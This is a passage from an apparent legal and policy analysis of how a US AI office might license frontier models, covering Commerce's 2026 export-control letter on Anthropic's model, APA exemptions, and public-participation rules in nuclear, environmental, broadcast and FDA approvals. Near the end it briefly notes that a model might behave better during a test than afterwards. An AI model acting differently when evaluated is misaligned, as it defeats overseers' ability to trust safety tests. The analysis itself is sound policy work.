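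Section 4821(a), reproduced in govinfo's *Title 50*, exempts functions exercised under the Act from much of the APA. They "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 to 559, and 701 to 706 of Title 5. Sections 551 and 553 to 559 contain the APA's definitions and its requirements for notice and comment, formal hearings, and informal decisions and licenses, for which they set minimum duties. Sections 701 to 706 cover judicial review.

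The exemption does not mention section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request records about export controls. It also has two exceptions, one of which concerns civil penalties. Commerce would have had to offer Anthropic a formal hearing before fining it for violating the letter, but it did not have to offer one before imposing the license requirement.

Section 4821(a) also does not remove any procedures that the export control statute itself requires. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read section 4817, must come before it identifies an emerging technology. This is probably the best argument that the department should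 have consulted the public, but it wouldn't help much if the military intelligence regulation was enough by itself to support Commerce's letter.

Section 4821(c) requires the President to give two congressional committees advance notice of proposed changes to the export regulations. A letter to one company doesn't formally change the regulations, so Commerce could argue that this duty didn't apply either.

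The exemption would not cover a new AI office unless Congress gave the office its own exemption or placed its approval power in the export control statute. The exemption also doesn't apply to OpenAI's case if the White House offices only made a request, because a request isn't a function exercised under that statute.

### What the APA would have required

Even without the exemption, Commerce probably wouldn't have needed public comment before sending the June 12 letter. Anthropic had no export license for the models and hadn't applied for one, so the letter was arguably a rule of particular applicability, like a risk threshold for one named developer. Even if it was a rule, Commerce could have served notice on Anthropic alone, and it would have had a good claim to the foreign affairs or good cause exception. A general export control on every model with certain capabilities would more clearly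 have been a rule. Rozenshtein describes the is-informed letter as a way to avoid the delay of notice and comment.

If Anthropic had applied for the license, the APA would ordinarily have required a decision within a reasonable time and brief reasons for any refusal. Commerce instead removed the license requirement, first for some users and then for everyone. Those decisions favoured the applicant, so the APA probably did not require public comment or even an explanation.

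The exemption therefore hurt Anthropic more than it hurt the public. Under the APA, a court could have asked whether Commerce had examined the evidence and reasonably explained why it restricted these models and not others with similar abilities.

Other departments had a smaller role than they do in ordinary export licensing, where State, Defense and Energy review applications. Kessler testified that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and didn't require one. He said that for is-informed letters, BIS and other departments "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of Commerce handled assessment, and cited CAISI.

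### Is access to a hosted model an export?

A hosted model stays on the developer's servers while users send it prompts and receive answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that users abroad gain access to a capability while the technology stays in the United States. If that isn't an export, Commerce may have had no power to restrict it. A challenger could also argue that the department acted outside the statute and so lost its exemption from the APA. The government would reply that even a mistaken decision under the statute is a function exercised under it, so the exemption still applies.

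BIS's past practice supports the challenger's case that the bureau lacked authority over remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Together with the opinions, the bill suggests that BIS didn't already have this power, although Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

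The rules for foreign nationals inside the United States create another problem for Commerce. Giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

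Commerce could respond that access lets a rival copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to a huge number of questions. According to the Harvard essay, this argument probably would not work, because the regulations exclude object code even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

Rozenshtein discusses two other things Commerce might control, the model's answers and its weights. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter restricted entire models, not just dangerous answers. The weights fit the definition best. A control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

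An Anthropic customer sued over the letter on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### De facto licensing or an urgent security decision?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letters, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to licensing that Congress hasn't authorised. The think tank worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor. It doesn't show that either has happened, but public criteria and written reasons would make such favouritism easier to detect. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and transparent process set by statute.

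However, the government believed it had found a dangerous flaw in a model already available to the public. A typical comment period lasts at least 30 days, but the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18. Publishing the evidence for comment could also have taught attackers the technique before Anthropic blocked it. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate.

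Urgency is a good reason to act before taking comment if the danger was as serious as Sacks said. It is a much weaker reason if Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, since the government left those models available. Urgency also doesn't explain why the government kept the framework secret after working on it for two months. The framework may contain some sensitive security information, but it is harder to see why the public couldn't know which kinds of models it covers.

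Commerce could have acted immediately and published general criteria later. Mayer Brown suggests that, once the department had identified the technical features that worried it, it could have added a control to a temporary category on the public export list so that all developers would know the threshold. Kessler told Congress that he expected more government rules on frontier model releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

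## Which licensing laws do require public comment or a hearing?

Congress often lets the public take part in individual licensing decisions, even though the APA doesn't. Federal law lets outsiders object before a company builds a nuclear reactor, runs a large source of air pollution, discharges waste into a river or renews a television license. Their powers vary a lot. Someone who lives near a planned reactor may be able to join the case as a party, while someone downstream of a factory can usually comment and read the reply.

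### Nuclear reactors

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act provides for two kinds of hearing. In a licensing proceeding, the NRC must grant a hearing if "any person whose interest may be affected" asks for one, and admit that person as a party, according to the U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review*. Lawyers call this a contested hearing. The NRC must also hold a "mandatory" hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody asks for one.

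To get a contested hearing, a member of the public needs standing and at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that something is wrong with the application. The NRC usually presumes that people who live within about 50 miles of a planned reactor have standing. Getting a contention admitted is harder. The NRC's rules require it to raise an issue that matters to the licensing decision, cite facts or expert opinion, and identify the part of the application it disputes. A contention normally can't challenge the NRC's own regulations.

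If the AI office copied these rules, a contention that frontier models are too dangerous would fail. A group would have a better chance if it pointed out that the safety case relies on monitoring to catch attackers within an hour, and produced an expert who says a typical attack takes 20 minutes. If the office's regulations already required a 200-hour test, nobody could use the hearing to argue for 300 hours.

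Challengers can read most of a reactor application in advance because the NRC puts it online. The NRC must rule on any hearing request, and it can't exclude a subject from the hearing if that subject matters to its decision. The NRC considered emergency drills when it issued licenses, so in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that kept the results of those drills out of licensing hearings.

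The right to a hearing also covers license amendments. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC let the operator vent radioactive krypton gas without first holding a hearing that residents had requested. The D.C. Circuit held in *Sholly v. NRC* (1980) that the residents were entitled to that hearing. Congress then changed the law to let an amendment take effect before a hearing if it involves "no significant hazards consideration". The NRC normally still has to give the public notice and a chance to comment first. An AI statute based on section 189a would need a similar provision, since developers update models far more often than utilities alter reactors.

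### A reactor application in Texas

Long Mott Energy, a Dow subsidiary, applied on March 31, 2025 to build four reactors at a chemical site in Calhoun County, Texas. The NRC accepted the application for review in May. In June it published a notice inviting hearing requests, and San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, an environmental group, filed one on August 11, according to the NRC's *Long Mott Energy, LLC; Establishment of Atomic Safety and Licensing Board* (2025). The group had already obtained a protective order that let it see some sensitive parts of the application.

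The request went to a three-member licensing board with legal and technical expertise. Waterkeeper had raised four contentions but withdrew its claim that the company's plans for containing radioactive material did not account for accidents worse than those the plant was designed to withstand. The board scheduled oral argument for October on the group's standing and the remaining three contentions (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, 2025).

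In January 2026 the board admitted Waterkeeper as a party. ExchangeMonitor's *San Antonio Waterkeeper group allowed to intervene in Texas SMR case* (2026) reports that the group was admitted because of its financial concerns. The resulting dispute was narrow. According to an NRC transcript, the board had ordered a hearing on whether a federal award covered at least half of the plant's construction costs, and the parties then argued over whether that question had become moot and whether Waterkeeper could amend it.

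Long Mott appealed against Waterkeeper's admission to the case in February, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026). By August, Waterkeeper had asked the NRC's commissioners for review, and the company was urging them to refuse in its *Answer Opposing San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper's Petition for Discretionary Review* (2026). The petition suggests that the group had lost at least part of its case before the board.

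Meanwhile, NRC staff review the application's safety and environmental effects. Even if no one challenges the application, the NRC can issue the permit only if it makes the findings its regulations require. If a challenger wins on a contention, the applicant may have to fix the problem or lose the permit. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), generally only parties to the proceeding can later challenge an NRC license in court.

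This kind of right let Waterkeeper make a large company defend a particular claim before independent judges, which no commenter can do. But the group needed lawyers and evidence, and it got into the case by raising a financial issue.

### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to streamline its hearings. That November, the NRC (2025) rescinded some of its rules on hearing management and formal adjudication. It then made larger changes to contested and mandatory hearings.

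A new NRC rule for contested hearings took effect on December 3, 2026. Hearings generally used to wait until the staff had finished their review, according to the proposed rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Now a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the public still has 60 days to request a hearing in the most complex cases, but only 45 or 30 days in simpler ones. In a complex case, the board then has 135 days to decide the admitted contentions.

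In these cases, the NRC aims to finish the hearing 262 days after it publishes the hearing notice. If the rule had applied to Long Mott, the target date would have been in late February 2026, only about five weeks after the board let Waterkeeper join the hearing.

The rule doesn't change who has standing or make contentions harder to admit. After public comment, the NRC also dropped a proposal to make challengers set out more of their case at the start. But the shorter deadlines still favour people who already have experts and lawyers. On its blog *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis says it expects the rule to require more effort earlier in a case. According to Gayed, the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests, and expects to grant requests in about 60 per cent of them.

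The NRC changed the mandatory hearing more fundamentally. For decades, this hearing checked whether the staff had reviewed the application properly, and the public could watch but not take part. In April 2026, the NRC removed its requirement for environmental findings in these hearings. It argued in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) that section 189a doesn't specify any findings or how a hearing must be held.

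In June, the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) turned the mandatory hearing into a public meeting held about 30 days after docketing. A staff facilitator runs the meeting, and members of the public have up to three hours to speak, five minutes at a time. They can send written comments for another two weeks. Staff have to answer questions at the meeting or in a later summary, and are expected to take comments into account "as appropriate", but they don't have to explain why they rejected an objection.

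Three Mile Island Alert objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) that the hearing now produces no findings and takes place before the staff write the safety review. The NRC is right that more people can now speak without hiring a lawyer. But the critics have a good point about timing, because people can't comment on mistakes in a review that doesn't exist yet.

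The NRC made both changes without taking public comment. It said the April rule was procedural, and that taking comment on the June policy wasn't in the public interest because the new hearings would let the public participate. If Congress told the AI office only to "hold a hearing" on each safety case, the office could plausibly offer a similar meeting, though *Loper Bright* makes that legally riskier.

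In November 2026, the NRC also narrowed its outside safety experts' reviews to focus on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

### Air pollution permits

The Clean Air Act lets the public comment both before a company builds a large polluting plant and when it needs a permit to run one. For major new sources in areas that meet air quality standards, section 165 requires a public hearing before construction. "Interested persons" can speak or write about the plant's pollution, its pollution controls and the alternatives to it. Because they can raise alternatives, the hearing is broader than a dispute over one contention. If an AI statute used the same wording, someone could argue at the hearing that a developer should offer its model only to vetted users.

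Most large sources also need an operating permit under Title V of the Act, the kind of permit at issue in *Appalachian Power*. State agencies usually issue these permits, and section 502 requires them to offer an opportunity for public comment and a hearing. Anyone can comment, wherever they live. Under EPA regulations, the agency must make the application, draft permit and supporting material available and allow at least 30 days for comment. Companies can keep trade secrets confidential, but not their emissions data or the contents of the permit.

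The regulations also require the agency to respond in writing to every significant comment. If the agency ignores one, the commenter can take the matter to the EPA, which has 45 days to review a proposed permit. If the EPA doesn't object, anyone can petition it to do so within the next 60 days, normally on points raised during the comment period. The EPA must object if the petition shows that the permit violates the Act, and the petitioner can go to court if the EPA refuses.

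This gives the public an unusual second chance, because one agency checks another's decision. That arrangement would be harder to copy for AI if a single federal office both reviewed safety cases and issued approvals. But Congress could let commenters appeal to a separate board.

### Water discharge permits

Section 402 of the Clean Water Act lets the EPA issue a permit to discharge pollution "after opportunity for public hearing", the phrase at issue in *Seacoast* and *Dominion*. Most permits get a comment period but no hearing. The EPA, or a state that runs its own program, publishes a draft permit with an explanation, takes comments for at least 30 days, and holds a public hearing if there is enough interest. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in *Costle v. Pacific Legal Foundation* (1980), after the EPA extended a permit for a Los Angeles sewage plant without a hearing.

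Anyone can take part, and the statute requires each application and permit to be available to the public. EPA regulations require the agency to answer significant comments when it issues the final permit. Someone who commented on an EPA permit can appeal to the agency's Environmental Appeals Board, which can send the permit back if the response was inadequate. A new plant normally has no permit while the appeal is pending, so an unanswered comment can delay the plant.

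In *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2005), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered plans that resemble safety cases. Large livestock farms had to write plans for spreading manure without polluting nearby water. The EPA had let the farms get permits without the permitting agency reviewing the plans or including their terms in the permits. The court held that the agency had to review the plans and that the EPA had unlawfully excluded the public from the permitting process.

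The court's reasoning depended on the Clean Water Act, which provides for public participation in developing pollution limits. The manure plans contained the real limits on each farm's pollution, so the public couldn't take part without seeing them. Similarly, if an AI approval required a developer to follow the safeguards in its own safety case, most of the real requirements would be in the safety case. A statute that opened only the approval letter to comment would leave most of those requirements out of public review.

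### Broadcast licenses

The Communications Act lets a "party in interest" file a petition to deny a broadcast license. For most applications, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must publish notice and wait at least 30 days before granting the license. The petition must allege specific facts that, if true, would suggest that granting the license is against the public interest. Someone with personal knowledge of the facts generally has to swear to them.

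Under section 309(d), the FCC must hold a hearing if the petition raises a "substantial and material question of fact", or if the FCC can't find that the license would serve the public interest. If it grants the license without a hearing, it must give a short statement of reasons that addresses every substantial issue in the petition. A court can send the decision back if the FCC fails to do this. People who don't qualify as parties in interest can file informal objections, which carry fewer procedural rights.

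At first, the FCC largely limited petitions to people who had an economic stake or whose signals a new station would disrupt. That changed after civil rights activists and a church group accused WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, of discriminating against Black viewers, who made up almost half of its potential audience. The FCC refused to let them intervene and renewed the station's license for a year. In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the D.C. Circuit held that responsible representatives of the audience could take part, and required a hearing. The FCC held one and renewed the license again, but the court overturned that renewal in 1969.

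A petition to deny could suit AI approvals quite well. A former employee who saw the developer cut its safety tests short could say so in a sworn statement, and the office would have to address that evidence. But most people have no inside knowledge, and a petitioner who could only guess at what happened would probably not get a hearing. Congress would also have to decide whether a model's users, or people its misuse might harm, count as parties in interest.

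### Environmental review as a back door

If the AI statute didn't provide for public participation, an advocacy group might turn to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Granting a license can count as a federal action, even if a private company does the work.

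In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that under NEPA, the NRC's predecessor couldn't leave environmental issues out of reactor hearings that considered safety. But the Atomic Energy Act already required those hearings, whereas the AI office in the running example doesn't have to hold any.

The public's right to comment also depends on how much environmental review the license needs. Since 2023, NEPA has required an agency that announces a full impact statement to ask the public for comments on the project's effects and alternatives. NEPA itself doesn't require comment on a shorter environmental assessment. Government-wide regulations used to require more, such as comment on a draft impact statement, but the White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded them in 2025. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, some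 of which are changing. The NRC proposed new NEPA rules in July 2026 and planned to finish them in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

NEPA would probably not require much review of an AI approval, because it covers only effects that follow closely from a change in the physical environment. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near Three Mile Island wanted the NRC to consider the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them because their fear came from the risk of an accident, and a risk isn't itself an effect on the physical environment. The same reasoning would exclude anxiety about AI, and probably job losses and fraud.

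Someone could instead argue that a model might help a terrorist release a pathogen, which would affect the physical world. Courts have disagreed about similar arguments in nuclear cases. The Ninth Circuit held in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) that the NRC couldn't simply refuse to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a nuclear waste store. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009, finding an attack too remote from the NRC's decision to renew an older New Jersey reactor's license. Approving an AI model is similarly removed from the harm, since a criminal would have to choose to use the model and then carry out the attack.

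Running a popular model has the more ordinary effect of using a lot of electricity, and data centers can increase pollution and water use. But the office would be approving a model, which the developer might run in existing data centers. Other authorities would usually approve any new data center separately.

The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, mainly to carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for not properly studying the effects of extra drilling in Utah and extra refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It said agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should defer substantially to agencies on how much to study. An AI office that excluded power plants and data centers from its review would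 have a strong defence.

The office might also avoid individual reviews by adopting a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. The NRC used one for its April 2026 rule on mandatory hearings. A broad exclusion for model approvals would be easy to defend for ordinary chatbots, but perhaps not for a model that would control chemical plants. Agencies generally have to allow for extraordinary circumstances, but an advocacy group would still have to show why a particular model needed further review.

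### Wording that would bring in the public

If Congress wanted public participation in approvals of safety cases, it could borrow wording from existing laws. The likely effects on the AI office would depend on which wording it chose.

| Wording in the AI statute | Closest model | What the public would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| "An opportunity for public comment" | Clean Air Act, section 502 | A chance to send written objections |
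| "After opportunity for public hearing" | Clean Water Act, section 402 | Notice and a chance to comment, with a meeting if enough people want one |
| "Shall hold a hearing" | Atomic Energy Act, mandatory hearing | A hearing on every application, possibly just a public meeting |
| A hearing for "any person whose interest may be affected", who becomes a party | Atomic Energy Act, contested hearing | Party status for people with standing and an admissible objection |
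| "Any party in interest may file" a petition to deny | Communications Act, section 309(d) | A reasoned answer to substantial issues, and a hearing if important facts are in dispute |
| "On the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" | APA, section 554 | A formal hearing, but only parties can use most of its procedures |
| A copy of each application "shall be available to the public" | Clean Water Act, section 402 | Access to the safety case, with no right to a reply |

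Of these phrases, "hearing" is the riskiest to put in a statute, because agencies and courts have used it for anything from an exchange of letters to a trial. "Public comment" is clearer, but the duty to answer comments on air and water permits comes from EPA regulations, which the EPA could try to change. Congress would do better to write a duty to answer comments into the AI statute itself.

For example, the statute could read: "The office may not approve a model until it has published the safety case, allowed at least 30 days for public comment, and responded in writing to every significant comment. The office may withhold from the published safety case information that would help someone cause serious harm."

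## How does the FDA approve drugs and devices without public comment?

The FDA approves each new drug or high-risk device by issuing an order on one company's application. The APA therefore doesn't require a comment period, and Congress hasn't added one to the statute that governs these approvals, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA staff review the evidence confidentially and direct their questions to the applicant. Proposals to license frontier models often use the FDA as their example. An AI law that closely copied its process would leave most of the public out until after regulators had approved a model.

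### A new drug, from application to decision

Suppose a company has developed a heart drug. Long before it applies for approval, it can ask the FDA for a meeting to agree on the design and size of its clinical trials. Section 505 of the Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, requires the FDA to put any agreement in writing. Once testing begins, the FDA can't change the agreement unless the company consents or a senior reviewer identifies a substantial scientific issue. The two sides can therefore settle in private much of what will count as proof of safety. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA doesn't reveal that a company has applied to test a drug on people unless that fact is already public, although a government register lists many of the trials themselves.

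The application for approval contains full reports of the studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then has 180 days to reach a decision, or longer if the company agrees.

FDA staff and the company talk throughout the review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* requires the FDA to discuss scientific, medical and procedural issues with the company by telephone, letter or meeting. Reviewers try to point out easily corrected faults as soon as they find them, and if the drug is new, they offer the company a progress meeting after about 90 days. If the two sides disagree about the science, the company can suggest that the FDA bring in outside experts.

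Outsiders can't follow this exchange. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), by the consumer advocacy group CSPI, quotes an FDA regulation that keeps all data in a drug application from the public until the agency sends an approval letter, even if the company has announced that it applied. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has a similar rule for biological products such as vaccines, but lets the FDA commissioner release a summary of selected data.

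If the FDA won't approve the drug as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists every deficiency it has found and, where possible, recommends fixes. The company can then correct the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to refuse. Under the 2001 Code of Federal Regulations, makers of identical or similar drugs also received notice of the hearing. A patient who thinks the FDA is about to approve a dangerous drug has no equivalent right.

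### A high-risk device

A device such as an artificial heart valve takes a similar route under section 515 of the Act. The FDA again has 180 days to decide, and the applicant can ask for a meeting within the first 100 days to hear about any deficiencies. The applicant can also insist that a panel of outside experts study the application, unless the panel would mostly repeat an earlier review. The public can't insist on a panel, even though a panel meeting would be its main chance to speak.

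Unlike drug law, however, section 515 lets "any interested person" petition for a review of a device's approval, either through a formal hearing under section 554 of the APA or through a study by a committee of experts from outside the agency. The FDA must hold the hearing unless it finds that the petition lacks good cause. If a committee studies the approval instead, the FDA must publish the committee's report, then affirm or reverse the approval and give its reasons.

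If Congress copied this provision, an advocacy group that thought a developer's safeguard tests were too easy could have independent experts examine the confidential results, though the group wouldn't see them itself. In that respect, a petition is more useful than a comment. But it comes after the approval, and section 515 doesn't automatically suspend the approval while the petition is pending. A company that loses can stop selling a heart valve or shut down a hosted model, but it can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

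### Summaries and citizen petitions

The public learns much more after an approval. Within 48 hours of approving a new drug, the FDA must publish a summary review that covers the conclusions of each group of reviewers, any disagreements among them or with the company, and how those disagreements were resolved. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it must also publish the main review documents within 30 days. The FDA first removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. These documents can help someone who wants to challenge the approval or warn doctors, but they come too late to affect the original decision.

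Anyone can file a citizen petition at any time. According to an FDA report to Congress, petitioners can ask the agency to issue, change or revoke a regulation or order, or to take or refrain from any other administrative action. They can request a delay in an approval's effective date through a separate petition. Some of the medical groups that sued in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* had filed citizen petitions opposing the abortion drug mifepristone.

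Unlike a letter, a citizen petition gets a formal decision, though often a slow one. Congress gave the FDA 150 days to decide certain petitions that could delay generic and similar drugs, because brand-name companies were using such petitions against their competitors. A petitioner who objects to a new drug before approval has to guess what the application contains. Someone opposing a frontier model would have the same difficulty, and much less time if the office decided within weeks.

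### Advisory committees

The FDA's closest equivalent to public comment on a pending drug is an advisory committee meeting. The company and FDA staff each present their analysis to a panel of outside experts, who discuss it in public and often vote. Patients, doctors and other members of the public can speak during an open hearing. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote or answer the speakers, and it can skip the meeting. If it skips the meeting for a drug with a new active ingredient, it has to explain why when it announces its decision.

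Advisory committees used to have a lot of influence on FDA decisions. RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* reports on a study in which the FDA agreed with 262 of 298 committee votes (88 per cent). But the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021.

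Advisory committee meetings became rarer still under the second Trump administration. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) counts 14 across the agency in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that in September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug center, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to "get away" from panels on individual drugs because he didn't think they were needed. Tidmarsh left the following month. The FDA went against the committee in three of the seven 2025 cases counted by the investment bank Jefferies, according to *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). Seven cases are too few to show much, but the rate from 2020 to 2024 was only 16 per cent. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's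 *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

Officials complain that the meetings are slow and expensive and that some members have conflicts of interest. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that it had spent millions of dollars preparing for a meeting that the FDA cancelled. The FDA rejected the drug two months later. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the drug center, thinks the agency needs public meetings most when politicians might influence its decisions. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members.

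The FDA went from consulting advisory committees on most new drugs to consulting them on hardly any, without Congress changing the law. An AI statute that allowed but did not require the office to convene a committee could therefore give the public very little input.

### The release of refusal letters

Until 2025, the FDA usually published a complete response letter, which refuses approval, only if it later approved the drug. Companies could describe an unpublished refusal however they liked. A 2015 FDA study found that their announcements left out 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *FDA publishes full texts of response letters to drug applications*. When the FDA had asked for another clinical trial, companies did not mention this 40 per cent of the time.

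In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 letters in a public database and called this "radical transparency". All of them concerned products it had since approved, and *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) points out that the vast majority were already on the agency's website. The FDA made a bigger change that September by releasing 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It also promised to publish future letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed.

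Publishing complete response letters promptly may conflict with the regulation that keeps pending applications closed, a concern one lawyer raised according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* cites the Freedom of Information Act, section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the agency's own disclosure rules as authority. CSPI, which supports disclosure, recommends changing the regulations and thinks a new statute may be necessary.

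Outsiders can now read the FDA's objections in a refusal letter while the company is still trying to answer them, and could send in evidence or file a citizen petition before the company resubmits. But nobody has to reply to these outsiders within the review, and the FDA sends no refusal letter for a drug it approves at the first attempt. Outsiders still can't see those applications, which are the ones that people who think the agency is too lenient would most want to see.

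### FDA decisions that do take comment

The FDA takes public comment when a decision covers more than one company. When a business petitions to use a new food additive, section 409 of the Act requires the FDA to publish notice of the petition. If the FDA agrees, it issues a regulation on how the additive may be used, and anyone adversely affected can object and ask for a hearing. Other manufacturers can generally rely on the regulation too, which makes it a rule in the ordinary sense. For certain food standards, the U.S. Code (2010) requires the FDA to publish a proposal and let "all interested persons" give their views.

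Device classification also affects whole groups of products. Some types of high-risk device were on sale before Congress began requiring approval in 1976. Before the FDA can require approval for all devices of one such type, it must publish a proposed order, hold a panel meeting and consider comments from patients, insurers, doctors and others. The FDA imposed these requirements by regulation until 2012, when Congress switched to "administrative orders" and set aside the APA's usual procedures but kept the comment period. Congress can therefore require comment on a decision even if it is called an order.

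Tobacco law goes further and requires public comment on individual products. If a company wants to market a cigarette as less harmful than others, the U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products* requires the FDA to publish the application, apart from confidential material, and ask for comments. The FDA must also send the application to a scientific advisory committee. Before deciding, it must consider the comments and whether the product would lead non-smokers to start smoking.

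In May 2026, the FDA invited comments on renewing its permission for two low-nicotine cigarettes, VLN King and VLN Menthol King, made by 22nd Century Group. The FDA's *Modified Risk Tobacco Product Application* (2026) explains that staff will post the files in batches as they redact them. The comment period will last at least 120 days and stay open for at least 30 days after the last batch is posted. Commenters can also submit confidential evidence. This is a more useful precedent for an AI statute than drug approval, because the same agency takes comment on one company's product while protecting trade secrets. The long wait would be a serious drawback for a developer that releases several models a year.

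### Where the comparison with AI works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI* that mandatory testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other, since companies follow the testing rules closely when their next product depends on the outcome. Drug companies also make much of their money from new products, so they have a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust.

Parts of this fit frontier AI well. Training a leading model is expensive, so there may be only a few large developers, with enough staff and money to do the tests and paperwork. Companies that supply computing power could help the government detect large training runs that developers hadn't reported. Leading developers also release new models often, which should give them the same reason to behave well in front of the regulator.

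An AI model is much harder to define than a drug. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same product. A developer or customer can change what a model does by training it further or connecting it to new software, and it isn't obvious when the result counts as a new model. Device law partly addresses this problem by requiring further approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless the change follows a plan that the FDA approved in advance. An AI office could approve planned updates in the same way, but it would have to predict how much they would increase the model's capabilities.

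Carpenter and Ezell see a deeper problem in the tests for AI models. Evaluators don't have an established list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and they tend to test for dangers somebody has already imagined. Drug reviewers, by contrast, know to look for liver damage, can measure it, and can estimate how common it is from large trials. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed government stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

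A failed drug can usually sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal an unapproved model's weights. This raises the question of whether developers should need approval before training a model as well as before releasing it. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing promises about what happens after approval. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs approved in 2008. That is a bad sign for safety cases that depend on the developer continuing to monitor its users.

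Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. The FDA took decades to develop, starting in 1906 with powers to act against drugs already on sale, and lighter AI rules could help regulators learn what to test. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning from experience is a poor plan if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe.

### Does confidential review suit a risk to bystanders?

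Most of a drug's risks fall on the people who take it, although some drugs, such as antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria, also put others at risk. Patients hope to benefit, can read the label, usually have a doctor's advice, and can generally refuse the drug. By contrast, someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. In a confidential review, the developer would represent itself and probably its customers, leaving only the office's staff to represent everyone else.

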